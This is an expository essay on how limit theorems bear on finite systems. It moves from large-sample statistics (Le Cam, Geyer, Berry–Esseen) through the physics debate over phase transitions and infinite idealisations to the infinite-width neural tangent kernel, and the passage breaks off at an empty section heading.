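# Infinite limits in theories of learning and agency: what they say about finite systems

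## What a limit theorem says about a finite system

A limit theorem describes what happens to a quantity as some size, such as the number of observations or the number of parts in a machine, grows without bound. Theorists of learning and decision-making prove many such theorems because their equations often simplify at infinity. Random fluctuations average out, correction terms vanish, and a problem that nobody can solve for a thousand components may have a short solution for infinitely many. But all real networks and agents are finite. How much a limit theorem implies about a finite system is an old question in physics and statistics, and the statistical version requires the least mathematics.

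### Width, data and horizon

Theorists of learning and agency most often study limits in which the width of a network, the amount of data or the length of an agent's future goes to infinity.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The weights usually start as random numbers, and training repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on examples. A layer's width is the number of neurons in it. In a layer of 100 neurons with independently random weights, the average output changes noticeably from one random draw of the weights to the next. In a layer of 10,000, the typical change is ten times smaller, and as the width grows, the average approaches a fixed number.

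A data sample is the finite set of observations a learner draws conclusions from. If someone tosses a fair coin 100 times and uses the share of heads to estimate its probability of heads, the estimate will typically differ from the true value of 0.5 by about 0.05. With 10,000 tosses, it will typically differ by about 0.005.

An agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions and after each one receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Its horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards it counts. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and uses a discount factor of 0.9, so each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9. Its total discounted reward is about 6.5 over 10 steps, about 9.95 over 50 steps, and exactly 10 over an infinite horizon.

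### Limits, rates, uniformity and order

A sequence of values has the limit L if, for any tolerance, there is a size beyond which every value lies within that tolerance of L. The discounted totals have the limit 10, and for a tolerance of 0.1 the required size is 44 steps. The gap between the value at a given size and the limit is the finite-size error. The number 10 is a limit property, meaning a value that the finite totals approach. An actually infinite system, called a limit system, may or may not have that value too.

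The rate is how fast the finite-size error shrinks. In the discounting example, each extra step cuts the error by a tenth. The coin tosser's error shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of tosses, so each further correct decimal requires a hundred times as many tosses. The rate leaves out the constant in front, which can matter more than the rate. An error of 1000/n shrinks faster than an error of 1/√n but is larger for every n below a million.

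Convergence is uniform over a class of cases if, for any given tolerance, one finite size is enough for all of them. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 needs 44 steps to come within one per cent of its infinite-horizon total. With a factor of 0.99 it needs 459 steps, and with 0.999 it needs 4,603. Every factor below 1 has a sufficient horizon, but no horizon suffices for all of them, so the convergence is only pointwise. If the factors are all at most 0.99, then 459 steps suffice for every one, and the convergence is uniform over that class. Someone who does not know the discount factor cannot use the pointwise result to choose a horizon, because the horizon needed depends on that factor.

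When two quantities are taken to a limit, the result can depend on which goes first, in which case the limits do not commute. For example, if a machine fails with probability p on each run, its chance of failing at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance goes to 1 as n grows with p fixed, however small p is, but goes to 0 as p shrinks with n fixed. In a joint limit, where n grows and p shrinks so that their product stays at 1, it tends to 0.632. A machine with p = 0.001 has a 0.632 chance of failing at least once in 1,000 runs, so the joint limit is accurate here and the other two are not. Over a million runs, the same machine is almost certain to fail at least once, as in the limit with p fixed, so the right limit depends on the number of runs as well as on the machine.

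### Le Cam's remark and Geyer's proposal

A quantity that has a limit stays close to it once the system is large enough, but the definition of a limit doesn't specify how large. Lucien Le Cam, who did much to build the modern theory of large samples, concluded in his 1986 book *Asymptotic Methods in Statistical Decision Theory* that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, quotes the passage and gives an absurd example. An estimator is a rule for turning data into a guess at an unknown quantity. Geyer's estimator returns 42 for every sample of fewer than ten billion observations and otherwise returns whatever the standard method returns. The two rules are equivalent in the limit, so large-sample theory alone gives no reason to prefer either.

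This is hard to dispute logically, but statisticians differ over what to do about it. The sceptical blog post *asymptotically well all be dead* (2024) objects that nobody can know how large a sample the guarantee requires, because the answer depends on the unknown distribution behind the data. Estimating the variance from the sample raises the same problem, since nobody knows how large a sample that estimate needs either. The objection is sound when the distribution could be anything, but it fails for coin tosses. Whatever the coin's bias, the share of heads has a typical error of at most 1/(2√n), so 10,000 tosses bring it to 0.005 or less. The objection therefore applies to limits that are only pointwise, not to those with an error bound that holds across all the distributions under consideration.

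Most statisticians use limits out of need. The Amsterdam statistician Klaassen observes that data always come in finite amounts, so finite samples should be the core business of mathematical statistics, but finite-sample problems are typically hard to handle and people let the sample grow instead. According to van der Vaart (2012), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Asymptotic Statistics*, the results serve both to construct approximate tests and to compare the quality of procedures. His example of an approximate test is the t-test, which checks a hypothesis about an average by dividing the sample's deviation from the hypothesised value by an estimate of its spread. If there are enough observations, one may treat that ratio as if it followed the bell-shaped normal distribution. With only ten normally distributed observations, a two-sided test that uses this approximation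 and should raise a false alarm 5% of the time raises one about 8% of the time.

Le Cam's remedy was to state his results so that they could eventually become approximation results, claims about how far a given finite case lies from a simpler one. He conceded that the error bounds he could obtain were often too crude to be useful in practice. So he let n tend to infinity, asked his readers to think in terms of approximation anyway, and left them to check performance on the case at hand.

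Geyer derives the approximate normality of maximum likelihood estimates without letting the sample size n grow. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameter value under which the observed data would have been most probable. The logarithm of the data's probability, as a function of the parameter, is the log likelihood. The usual derivation lets the sample grow and uses the central limit theorem to conclude that the estimate is approximately normal. Geyer starts instead from the shape of the log likelihood. If it is exactly quadratic and its curvature K is a constant, then the estimate is exactly normal with variance 1/K, whatever the sample size and whether or not the observations are independent. By continuity, the estimate is nearly normal if the log likelihood for the data at hand is nearly of this form.

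The log likelihood can be close to quadratic for one set of 100 coin tosses but not for another. After 60 heads, it peaks at a heads probability of 0.6. At 0.5, about two standard errors away (a standard error is the typical error of the estimate), it is 2.01 lower than at the peak, and the parabola that matches the curve at its peak is 2.08 lower. After a single head, the log likelihood peaks at 0.01. At 0.03, again about two standard errors away, it is 0.92 lower than at the peak, while the matching parabola is 2.02 lower.

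Geyer's view is most persuasive where it makes no sense to imagine the data growing without limit. He asks how the number of school districts in Minnesota could go to infinity. He also analyses a genetic model in which every individual may be related to every other, so that no observation is independent of the rest. He checked the normal approximation for this model with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates many data sets from the fitted model and applies the estimator to each. With 500 individuals the approximation was not quite good enough, and a confidence interval for heritability needed correction for bias. With 2,000 the problem disappeared. Geyer calls asymptotics "only a heuristic" and uses simulation to find out whether it works. The justification for the bootstrap is also asymptotic, and Geyer admits this circularity but thinks it harmless in practice.

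The proposal has drawbacks, many of which he lists himself. A theory without a growing n cannot give rates of convergence, and this one also does not cover problems where nobody has specified a likelihood or where the parameter has infinitely many dimensions. An engineer who wants to know how much a network would gain from being twice as wide is asking about a rate, so the answer still requires a sequence of increasingly wide networks.

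### One hundred coin tosses

The central limit theorem implies that, as n grows, the distribution of the number of heads in n fair tosses, minus its mean and divided by its standard deviation (its typical spread), approaches a normal distribution. For 100 tosses the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. Sixty heads is two standard deviations above the mean, and the normal distribution gives a probability of 0.023 for a result at least that high. The exact probability, found by counting sequences of tosses, is 0.028. The approximation is about a fifth too low, which is good enough for many purposes.

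Further from the centre the picture changes.

| Event in 100 fair tosses | Normal approximation | Exact probability | Approximation divided by exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or more heads | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.80 |
| 70 or more heads | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.81 |
| 80 or more heads | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 |
| 90 or more heads | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 41 |

For 90 or more heads, the approximate probability is about forty times too large, but the absolute error is less than 10⁻¹⁵, compared with 0.006 for 60 or more. Whether the normal approximation is accurate at n = 100 therefore depends on the quantity of interest. It is good enough for a gambler with an even-money bet on the total, but not for an insurer pricing the rare event, because the accuracy of the premium depends on the ratio of the approximate probability to the true one.

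A standard correction improves the first figure but makes the last one worse. Because heads come in whole numbers, textbooks recommend measuring from 59.5 instead of 60, which brings the first figure to 0.0287, against an exact value of 0.0284. Measuring from 89.5 instead of 90 raises the last figure to about ninety times the exact value.

### From a limit to a finite claim

Andrew Berry in 1941 and Carl-Gustav Esseen in 1942 independently proved an explicit error bound for the central limit theorem. Let the observations be n independent draws from one distribution, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one, and let β be the average of their cubed absolute values. A large β indicates that rare, extreme values contribute much of the variation. The theorem approximates the distribution of the observations' sum divided by √n with a normal distribution. The Berry–Esseen inequality states that,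 for every n and every threshold, the probability of falling at or below the threshold differs between these two distributions by at most Cβ/√n, where C is a fixed number. This is the form Le Cam wanted, because it gives a margin of error for any given n.

The bound's usefulness depends on C. Esseen's first value was 7.59. For 100 fair tosses, where β is 1, that allows an error of 0.76 in a probability, which excludes almost nothing. Later work brought the general constant down to 0.469, and Hipp and Mattner proved in 2007 that 1/√(2π), about 0.399, suffices for fair coins (Zolotukhin, Nagaev and Chebotarev, 2018, *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality*). With that constant, the bound for 100 fair tosses is 0.0399. The largest actual error is 0.0398, at the middle of the distribution, so the bound is nearly exact here.

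It is still a bound on absolute error. For 90 or more heads, it guarantees only that the probability is at most about 0.04, which is too loose to be useful. The Chernoff bound keeps the share of heads fixed at 90% as the number of tosses grows, rather than keeping the distance from the mean fixed in standard deviations. It gives an upper limit of 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶, about seven times the exact probability, and it is also valid for any number of tosses.

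The factor β also shows where uniformity fails. For a coin that lands heads one time in a hundred, β is 9.9 and the guaranteed margin at 100 tosses is 0.40. Reaching the fair coin's 0.04 takes about 10,000 tosses. As heads become rarer, β grows without limit, and the actual distribution, as well as the bound, gets worse for a given number of tosses. A coin that lands heads once in a thousand tosses shows no heads in nine out of ten runs of 100, so the distribution is far from a bell curve. For any longer run, there is a rarer coin that behaves the same way. Over the class of all coins, then, the shape of the distribution converges to the normal only pointwise, even though the share of heads converges uniformly to the true probability.

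An explicit threshold does not guarantee relevance either. Esseen showed in 1956 that C cannot be smaller than about 0.4097, and the conjecture that this value suffices for every n is still open. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) proves it for all distributions with finite β once n reaches twice exp(10¹⁷), which has some 43 quadrillion digits. He and Cheng did not try to lower the threshold. The result is a mathematical advance on earlier limit statements, which could not rule out small excesses over 0.4097. For any sample a person could collect, the constant to use is still 0.469, except in special cases such as coins, where 0.4097 is known to hold at every n.

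### Questions to put to a limit result

The questions about the coin also apply to a physicist's account of boiling and to a theorem about infinitely wide networks. One is whether the behaviour found in the limit ever occurs in a finite system. For x between 0 and 1, the function xⁿ is continuous for every finite n, but its limit as n grows is 0 everywhere except at x = 1, where it jumps to 1. At n = 100 the function instead climbs steeply, from 0.37 at x = 0.99 to 1 at x = 1. Whether a steep climb is an adequate substitute for a jump depends on what the jump was needed for.

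Even if the behaviour appears at some finite size, it may not appear at realistic sizes. Finding out whether it does requires a convergence rate with its constant, an explicit bound, or a simulation of the kind Geyer recommends. Whichever is used must apply to the quantity of interest, as the difference between 60 and 90 heads shows.

A different limit might also have given a different answer, since one finite system fits into many infinite sequences. The blog post *Nine and sixty ways* (2022) argues that these sequences are more or less helpful rather than more or less correct. Clifton (2019), in *The Puzzle of Asymptotic Argument*, suggests treating each choice of limit as a model of the finite case, which keeps some features, discards others and can be wrong. He points to "superefficient" estimators, which look excellent in the standard large-sample theory but perform badly on real samples.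 The standard example, due to Joseph Hodges, gives the sample average unless that average is closer to zero than n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size, in which case it gives zero. For any fixed true mean, it does at least as well in the limit as the sample average, and it does far better when the true mean is zero. But with 10,000 observations, a standard deviation of 1 and a true mean of 0.05, the sample average typically misses by 0.01, while Hodges's rule almost always gives zero and so misses by 0.05. If the true mean shrinks as the sample grows, staying at half the cut-off, the disadvantage rises from a factor of five at 10,000 observations to a factor of fifty at a hundred million. This failure doesn't show up in a limit that holds the true mean fixed, but it does in one that lets the mean change with n.

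## Phase transitions and the dispute over infinite systems in physics

A phase transition is an abrupt change in the bulk properties of a substance, as when water boils or a magnet reverses. At atmospheric pressure, water turns to steam at 100 °C, and its density falls by a factor of about 1,600. Thermodynamics, the theory of bulk quantities such as temperature, pressure and density, treats that fall as a jump. Statistical mechanics derives the same quantities from the behaviour of molecules. Its standard derivation gives a smooth curve for any finite number of molecules and a jump only for an infinite number. A litre of water contains a finite number of molecules, about 3 × 10²⁵.

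In the thermodynamic limit, the number of particles N and the volume V go to infinity together while the density N/V stays fixed. Some theorists of deep learning appeal to this limit for networks with very many neurons. Physicists were slow to agree that they needed it to explain phase transitions, and at a 1937 meeting in memory of Van der Waals, Hendrik Kramers put the question to a vote. The philosophical dispute became prominent with Robert Batterman's 2002 book *The Devil in the Details*. It concerns what the need for the limit implies about real systems, which are finite, such as a kettle of boiling water.

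### A magnet with finitely many spins

In statistical mechanics, the probability of a microscopic state with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The sum of these factors over all states is the partition function Z. The free energy is −kT ln Z, and its derivatives give bulk quantities such as magnetisation. In the usual models of finitely many particles, Z is a sum of smooth positive terms, so the free energy and all its derivatives are smooth too. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, accepts this result as robust, though he admits that it is not a rigorous theorem about every possible system.

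The smallest magnet is a single spin, an atomic magnet that points up or down in an external field. Let h be the strength of its coupling to the field, divided by kT. Then Z = e^h + e^(−h), and the spin's average orientation is tanh h, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1 as the field changes from strongly downward to strongly upward. In the Ising model, neighbouring spins also tend to align with each other, which makes the calculation much harder. Below the temperature at which the material loses its magnetism, the curve of average orientation against field stays smooth but gets steeper as the number of spins grows.

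In an extreme case, N spins are coupled so strongly that they always point the same way. The magnet then has only two states, and its average orientation is tanh(Nh). The table shows the field needed to bring this average to 96% of its maximum at room temperature, assuming each spin has the magnetic moment of a single electron.

| Number of locked spins | Field for 96% alignment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 900 tesla |
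| 1,000,000 | 0.0009 tesla |
| 10²³ | 9 × 10⁻²¹ tesla |

The first field is about twenty times the strongest steady field in any laboratory. The last is roughly a hundred thousand times weaker than the smallest field the best magnetometers can resolve in a second, which is about 10⁻¹⁵ tesla. An experimenter who could follow this curve would see a jump.

How well the infinite magnet approximates a finite one depends on the quantity, as it did for the coin tosses. The logarithm of Z, divided by N, tends to |h|, which has a corner at zero field. The finite curve never lies more than (ln 2)/N from that limit, so the convergence is uniform. The average orientation converges only pointwise. Its limit at any fixed positive h is 1, but at h = 1/N it is 0.76 for every N. The slope of the orientation curve at zero field is N, so it has no finite limit. The order of limits also matters. At exactly zero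 field the average orientation is 0 for every N, but it tends to 1 if N goes to infinity first and a positive field then shrinks to zero.

### The case for an infinite system

Batterman starts from the thermodynamic definition of a phase transition as a singularity, a jump or divergence in some derivative of the free energy. Only infinite systems can have such singularities, yet the theory that uses them describes real boiling very well, so he argues that the infinite system is indispensable to explaining it. In 2005 he went further and wrote of "real singularities in the physical system". By 2010 he had called this wording sloppy and preferred to talk of a qualitative change at a given scale, but in the same paper he still denied that anyone could remove the idealisation, even in principle.

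The mathematical physicist David Ruelle also treats the systems of his theory as actually infinite, "because only infinite systems exhibit sharp phase transitions". His claim is more modest, since he expects the states of an infinite system to resemble those of large finite ones. It also leaves open whether anyone has observed a perfectly sharp transition, so Batterman's argument needs a stronger claim. The second premise of that argument is safe if "phase transition" means a singularity, but the evidence from kettles shows only a change too steep to resolve, and the premise is no longer obvious if the term means what happens in kettles.

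A better argument for indispensability comes from critical points, such as the temperature and pressure at which the difference between liquid and vapour disappears. Near a critical point, many quantities vary as a power of the distance from the critical temperature, and very different substances have the same exponents. Physicists explain this with the renormalisation group, a method that repeatedly groups particles into blocks and redescribes the system using the blocks. Systems have the same exponents if their descriptions approach the same fixed point, a description that further blocking leaves unchanged. But a system at this fixed point looks the same on every scale, so its parts must be correlated over unlimited distances. Palacios (2020), in *Phase Transitions in Science*, sets out the objection that no finite system has such correlations, so its sequence of descriptions never settles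 at the fixed point, however many particles it has.

### Norton's three shapes

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, replies that this reasoning confuses two uses of a limit. For Norton, an approximation is an inexact description of the real system. An idealisation is a different system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the real one. When a stone falls through thin air, the formula v = gt is an approximation to its early speed. A stone falling in a vacuum is an idealisation, because it is a second system, which v = gt describes exactly. An idealisation can always be turned into an approximation by keeping the description and dropping the second system. Some approximations, however, cannot be turned into idealisations, as Norton shows with three shapes.

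A capsule is a cylinder of radius 1 and length a with a hemisphere on each end. Its ratio of surface area to volume is (2πa + 4π)/(πa + 4π/3), which is 2.12 at a = 10 and 2.01 at a = 100, and tends to 2 as a grows. The capsules tend to an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is also 2. The limit property and the limit system agree, so the infinite cylinder is a good idealisation of a long capsule.

The ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3/r, where r is the radius, so it tends to 0 as the sphere grows. But no infinite sphere exists for which the ratio is 0, because a sphere consists of points at equal distance from a centre and no point in space is infinitely far from another. Zero is still a good approximation of the ratio for a very large sphere.

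The third shape is a sphere of radius 1 stretched in one direction into an ellipsoid of half-length a. For large a, its area is close to π²a and its volume is 4πa/3, so the ratio of area to volume tends to 3π/4, about 2.36. The ellipsoids also tend to the infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid therefore gives a value about 15% too low. The error persists however long the ellipsoid is, because the ellipsoid tapers along its whole length. Its radius halfway from the middle to the tip is always 0.87, but that point moves off to infinity as a grows, and the surface near any fixed point approaches a cylinder.

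The limits in this case also do not commute. The cylinder's area and volume are both infinite, so Norton has to define the ratio of area to volume as the limit for longer and longer pieces of the cylinder. Stretching the ellipsoid to infinity first and then lengthening the piece gives a ratio of 2, while measuring the whole ellipsoid at each stage of the stretching gives 3π/4 in the limit.

In a worse kind of failure, an infinite physical system can violate energy conservation and determinism even though every finite version of it obeys both. One example is an infinite line of equal masses, joined by identical springs and all at rest. Newton's laws allow the masses to stay at rest for ever, but they also allow them all to start moving with no outside push. Norton prescribes the motion (1/t)e^(−1/t) for two neighbouring masses, a function that starts so gently that all its derivatives are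 zero at t = 0. The second mass can move this way only if the third exerts a particular force on it, which fixes the third mass's motion. That motion in turn fixes the fourth mass's, and so on without end. In a finite chain the construction fails at the last mass, which has no further neighbour to drive it, so the chain conserves energy and has only one possible future.

The mathematical physicist Oscar Lanford faced a similar problem with infinitely many hard spheres and excluded the unwanted motions by limiting how far the spheres' positions could change. Norton objects that Lanford knew what to exclude only because he knew how finite systems behave. Lanford also derived the standard equation for dilute gases, using a limit with a different defect. The number n of spheres grows while their diameter d shrinks, with nd² fixed, so in the limit the spheres are points. When two spheres collide,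 the plane in which they touch determines how they rebound. Two points have no such plane, so the only equations left are three for momentum and one for energy, which are too few to determine six components of velocity.

### Whether physicists use the infinite system

Norton claims that the renormalisation group uses only limit properties. Each round of blocking replaces N particles with a smaller number of blocks and requires the partition function to stay the same. For an infinite system, the partition function is zero or infinite, so this requirement has no content. The calculations must therefore concern finite systems, which can be of any size, and the critical point appears as a point that the descriptions of these systems approach.

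From this he argues that the infinite system is never worth the risk, because it adds nothing if its properties agree with the limit properties, and physicists have to discard it if they disagree. If an experiment ever established a true discontinuity in boiling water, the result would refute the atomic theory of matter. Michael Fisher, a founder of the theory of critical phenomena, likewise noted that experiments on small samples show rounded peaks where the infinite theory has singularities.

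The reply to the argument from critical points is convincing and has numerical support. Palacios describes simulations from 1984 in which a finite Ising lattice came close to the behaviour of an infinite one after two rounds of blocking. After more rounds, its behaviour diverged from the infinite case, probably because the correlations had become as long as the lattice. Coming close for a while is enough for the critical exponents. Other models converge more slowly and need larger lattices.

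The claim that an infinite system adds nothing is weaker. It assumes that the limit properties are already known, but it may be easier to prove something about the infinite system and then show that large finite systems resemble it. Lanford defended infinite systems on these grounds, as the only precise way to remove complications at the boundary. Norton answers that in the chain of masses, the boundary is what keeps the motion under control. That is a good answer for the chain, but it doesn't show that every use of an infinite system is redundant.

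Symmetry breaking also seems to require an infinite system. In the standard theory, an infinite magnet at zero field has several equilibrium states, with the spins mostly up or mostly down, while a finite magnet has only one, with an average spin of zero. Fraser argues in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Finite Systems* that the properties of large finite systems may well explain why the standard account succeeds, so symmetry breaking does not decisively support the claim that infinite systems are indispensable.

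### Behaviour before the limit

Norton's distinction does not answer Le Cam's complaint, because a limit property by itself implies nothing about a given N. Butterfield adds the condition that the finite systems must already show a weaker version of the behaviour. He accepts that physicists can deduce the sharp transition only by taking N to infinity, but he argues that the weaker version does occur at finite N and that only this version is physically real. The limit then needs no justification beyond being mathematically convenient and accurate enough.

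He attributes the apparent mystery to the choice of quantity. Let g_N(x) be −1 for x below −1/N and 1 for x above 1/N, with a straight line of slope N in between. Let f_N be 0 if g_N is continuous and 1 if it is not. Then f_N is 0 for every finite N and 1 in the limit, which looks like a sudden change at infinity. But f_N doesn't measure how close g_N is to its limit, and g_N equals its limit outside an interval around zero that shrinks as N grows. Asking only whether a magnet's curve has a jump is like looking only at f_N. Batterman's argument depends on asking that question, and it loses most of its force if we ask how steep the curve is instead.

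The free energy of water in a kettle has no singularity, which raises the question of whether the water can boil. Butterfield endorses Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system undergoes a phase transition if the infinite limit of its free energy has a singularity. The definition can also require that N be large enough or the curve steep enough. With that requirement, water in a kettle still boils, but a square of four spins has no phase transition. The boundary between such cases is vague, as is the ordinary meaning of "boil".

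The proposal still faces the problem that one finite system belongs to many infinite sequences. A thin film can grow in all three dimensions or only in two, and the two limits have different critical exponents. Butterfield's discussion of films suggests how to choose. While correlations extend over distances much shorter than the film's thickness, the film behaves like a three-dimensional system. Closer to the critical point, the correlations extend as far as the film's thickness, and the film starts to behave like a two-dimensional system. So the better limit depends on the temperature as well as on the film. Butterfield also points out that his examples become unrealistic at large finite sizes. In a large enough body of gas, gravity and eventually the curvature of space would matter, and the standard model of the gas leaves out both. This doesn't affect his argument, because the steep curve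 appears at far smaller sizes.

A more serious gap is that "before the limit" could mean at N = 10¹⁰⁰. Palacios (2018), in *Had We But World Enough, and Time... But We Don't!*, therefore requires the behaviour to occur at values that real systems have. The limit of infinitely many particles meets this requirement, at least for magnets and for liquid and vapour near the critical point, where numerical results for finite systems exist. It is not clear that the limit of infinite time does. Statistical mechanics often explains equilibrium values as averages over an infinite time, and Palacios argues that even where the finite-time average comes close to the infinite one, it does not do so on realistic time scales. She concludes that a justification has to include the rate of convergence, and that the limit must be "controllable", meaning that one knows how large the parameter has to be.

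The magnet of locked spins shows why both sizes need checking. At zero field its average orientation is 0, because it is equally likely to point up or down. But this average describes a particular magnet only over a period long enough for it to reverse many times, and the typical wait for a reversal grows steeply with N. A refrigerator magnet keeps its direction for years. For the same reason, a real magnet would lag behind the curve in the table. With 10²³ spins, the infinite-N result describes equilibrium very accurately, but for practical purposes the magnet never reaches equilibrium.

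### From the infinite model to the finite target

An infinite model can still explain a phenomenon better than a finite one. *Infinite Idealizations in Science*, by Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues, summarises a paper in which Michael Strevens defends this view for population genetics. Genetic drift is the change in gene frequencies due to chance, such as which of a parent's genes a child happens to inherit. Biologists often remove drift from their models by assuming an infinite population. Strevens concedes that simply setting the population size to infinity does not produce a model, but he describes a way to transform the finite model into a genuine infinite one, which he thinks explains the phenomenon better. This fits his general theory of explanation, which holds that an idealisation is useful because it indicates that a factor makes no difference to what one wants to explain.

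Whether genetic drift matters depends on the time span. In the standard model without selection or mutation, a gene variant with a frequency of one half typically changes by 0.035 per generation in a population of 100, and by 0.00035 in a population of a million. Over a hundred generations, the larger population stays close to the infinite one, where the frequency never changes, so the infinite model explains that period well. But it gets the final outcome wrong, because in every finite population one variant eventually takes over by chance. This takes on average about 2.8 times as many generations as there are individuals, or 2.8 million generations for a population of a million.

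In *Unlocking Limits* (2020), James Nguyen and Roman Frigg give a general account of how to get from such a model to a claim about its target. They argue that users of a model always translate its features with a rule, called a key, much as a map reader uses a scale to turn centimetres into kilometres. Where the model's feature is a limit of the target's features, the key turns it into a claim about closeness. The infinite magnet's jump, for example, becomes a claim that a large magnet's orientation changes within a very narrow range of fields. This reading does not require anyone to believe in an infinite magnet or a real discontinuity. However, it depends on having the right key, which the infinite model cannot supply. An infinite cylinder could have come from capsules, for which the ratio of 2 is right, or from ellipsoids, for which it is wrong, and the cylinder alone does not show which.

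Some philosophers doubt that scientists need to make any such check. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan object that modellers do not start from a complete description and simplify it, so they cannot just reverse the steps. Angela Potochnik argues that scientists make little effort to eliminate idealisations or control their influence. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, agree that nobody can return to a full description of the world, since nobody has one. But they argue that a modeller should still show that the idealised model is close enough, in the respects that matter for the model's purpose, to something more realistic, which may itself be idealised.

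Their standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which ignores the volume of the molecules and the forces between them. Van der Waals's equation adds a constant for each. It reduces to the ideal gas law as the two constants go to zero, and it shows that the simpler law is reliable at low pressure and high temperature. Luo and Chua place the thermodynamic limit in the same category, because a large finite number of molecules is enough to account for critical phenomena, and they consider Batterman's worry "largely mitigated". They also cite John Earman's principle that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when the idealisation is removed. This principle rules out a perfectly sharp jump, which requires an infinite system, but not a very steep rise.

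The requirement is harder to meet where no well-behaved limit connects the two models. Flat spacetime, for example, is not simply the limit of a uniformly curved one as the cosmological constant shrinks to zero, because the energy changes discontinuously. Luo and Chua accept two looser kinds of evidence in such cases. The first is that the same feature appears in models with different assumptions. Physicists long suspected that the singularities in the first black-hole models came from the perfect symmetry those models assumed, until Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking derived singularities without it. The second is a record of predictions that get closer to measurements as the model improves. This is more demanding, because models that agree with each other can share the same mistake.

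## Infinitely wide networks whose features stay fixed

In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that training a neural network becomes a linear problem as the width of its layers goes to infinity. Width plays the role that the number of particles plays in the thermodynamic limit. Other theorists have since extended the result to most kinds of network in use. The theorem does not imply that networks of practical width behave this way, or that such behavior would explain why deep learning succeeds.

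### From random weights to a fixed kernel

Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons. Its input x is a list of numbers. Neuron j has a list of input weights w_j and one output weight a_j, and the network computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j a_j φ(w_j · x),

where w_j · x is the weighted sum of the inputs and φ is the activation function, a fixed curve such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). Before training, every weight is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution.

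The output f(x) is then a sum of m independent random terms divided by √m. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly normal over the random draws of the weights as m grows. The limit is therefore a Gaussian process, which is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The covariance of the outputs at x and x′ is the average of φ(w · x)φ(w · x′) over random w, which depends only on the two inputs and on φ. Radford Neal found this limit in the 1990s for one hidden layer, and in 2018 two groups, led by Jaehoon Lee and Alexander Matthews, extended it to deep networks.

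Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Because of the factor 1/√m, a single weight has an effect on the output of order 1/√m. Suppose that the output has to change by 1. If every neuron's weights move by about 1/√m in a helpful direction, each neuron contributes about 1/m, and the m contributions add up to 1. In a network with 10,000 neurons, then, each weight moves by about 0.01 from a starting size of about 1. Such small movements are enough because they all push the output the same way, whereas the initial weights largely cancel out. (Dividing the output by m instead of √m forces the weights to move further and leads to a different limit, in which the features do change.)

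Small movements also make the curvature of φ unimportant. Its effect on the output is of order m^(−3/2) per neuron, or at most 1/√m in total. A very wide network is therefore nearly linear in the changes to its weights, though still nonlinear in its input.

The neural tangent kernel k(x, x′) multiplies each weight's effect on the output at x by its effect on the output at x′, and adds up the products over all the weights. It measures how far a training step that corrects the output at x′ also shifts the output at x. For the network above,

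k(x, x′) = (1/m) Σ_j [φ(w_j · x)φ(w_j · x′) + a_j² φ′(w_j · x)φ′(w_j · x′)(x · x′)],

where φ′ is the slope of φ. This is an average over neurons, so it approaches a fixed number as m grows. Since the weights barely move, it also stays close to that number throughout training. Training under these conditions is the kernel regime, which many authors call "lazy".

### Solving the training equation

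Let r be the list of errors on the training examples, each one the output minus its target, and let training reduce half the sum of their squares in very small steps. The errors then follow the equation

dr/dt = −K r,

where t is training time and K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. With a constant K, the equation is linear. It splits into separate equations for the eigenvectors of K, which are patterns of error that K rescales without changing their shape. The scaling factor of a pattern is its eigenvalue λ, and the error in that pattern shrinks as e^(−λt).

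Suppose there are two training inputs, and the kernel value is 1 between each input and itself and 0.8 between the two. The kernel matrix has eigenvalue 1.8 for the pattern of equal errors and 0.2 for the pattern of opposite errors. Suppose also that the targets are 1 and 0 and both outputs start at 0.

| Training time | Error left in the average of the outputs | Error left in their difference | Output at first input (target 1) | Output at second input (target 0) |
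|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 17% | 82% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 37% | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 20 | below 0.01% | 1.8% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The network quickly gets the average of its two outputs right, which temporarily worsens its output at the second input, and then slowly separates the two outputs. The error in the average takes 2.6 units of time to fall to 1% of its initial value, and the error in the difference takes 23.

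The kernel also determines the network's outputs at new inputs. If the output starts at zero, the prediction at x after long training is k(x, X)K⁻¹y, where y is the list of targets and k(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. For a new input whose kernel value with each of the two training inputs is 0.9, this gives 0.5. This is the formula for kernel regression, a much older method, and the network's architecture affects it only through k. A random starting output adds random variation to the predictions, so the limit is again a Gaussian process at every training time.

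### The machine-checked theorem

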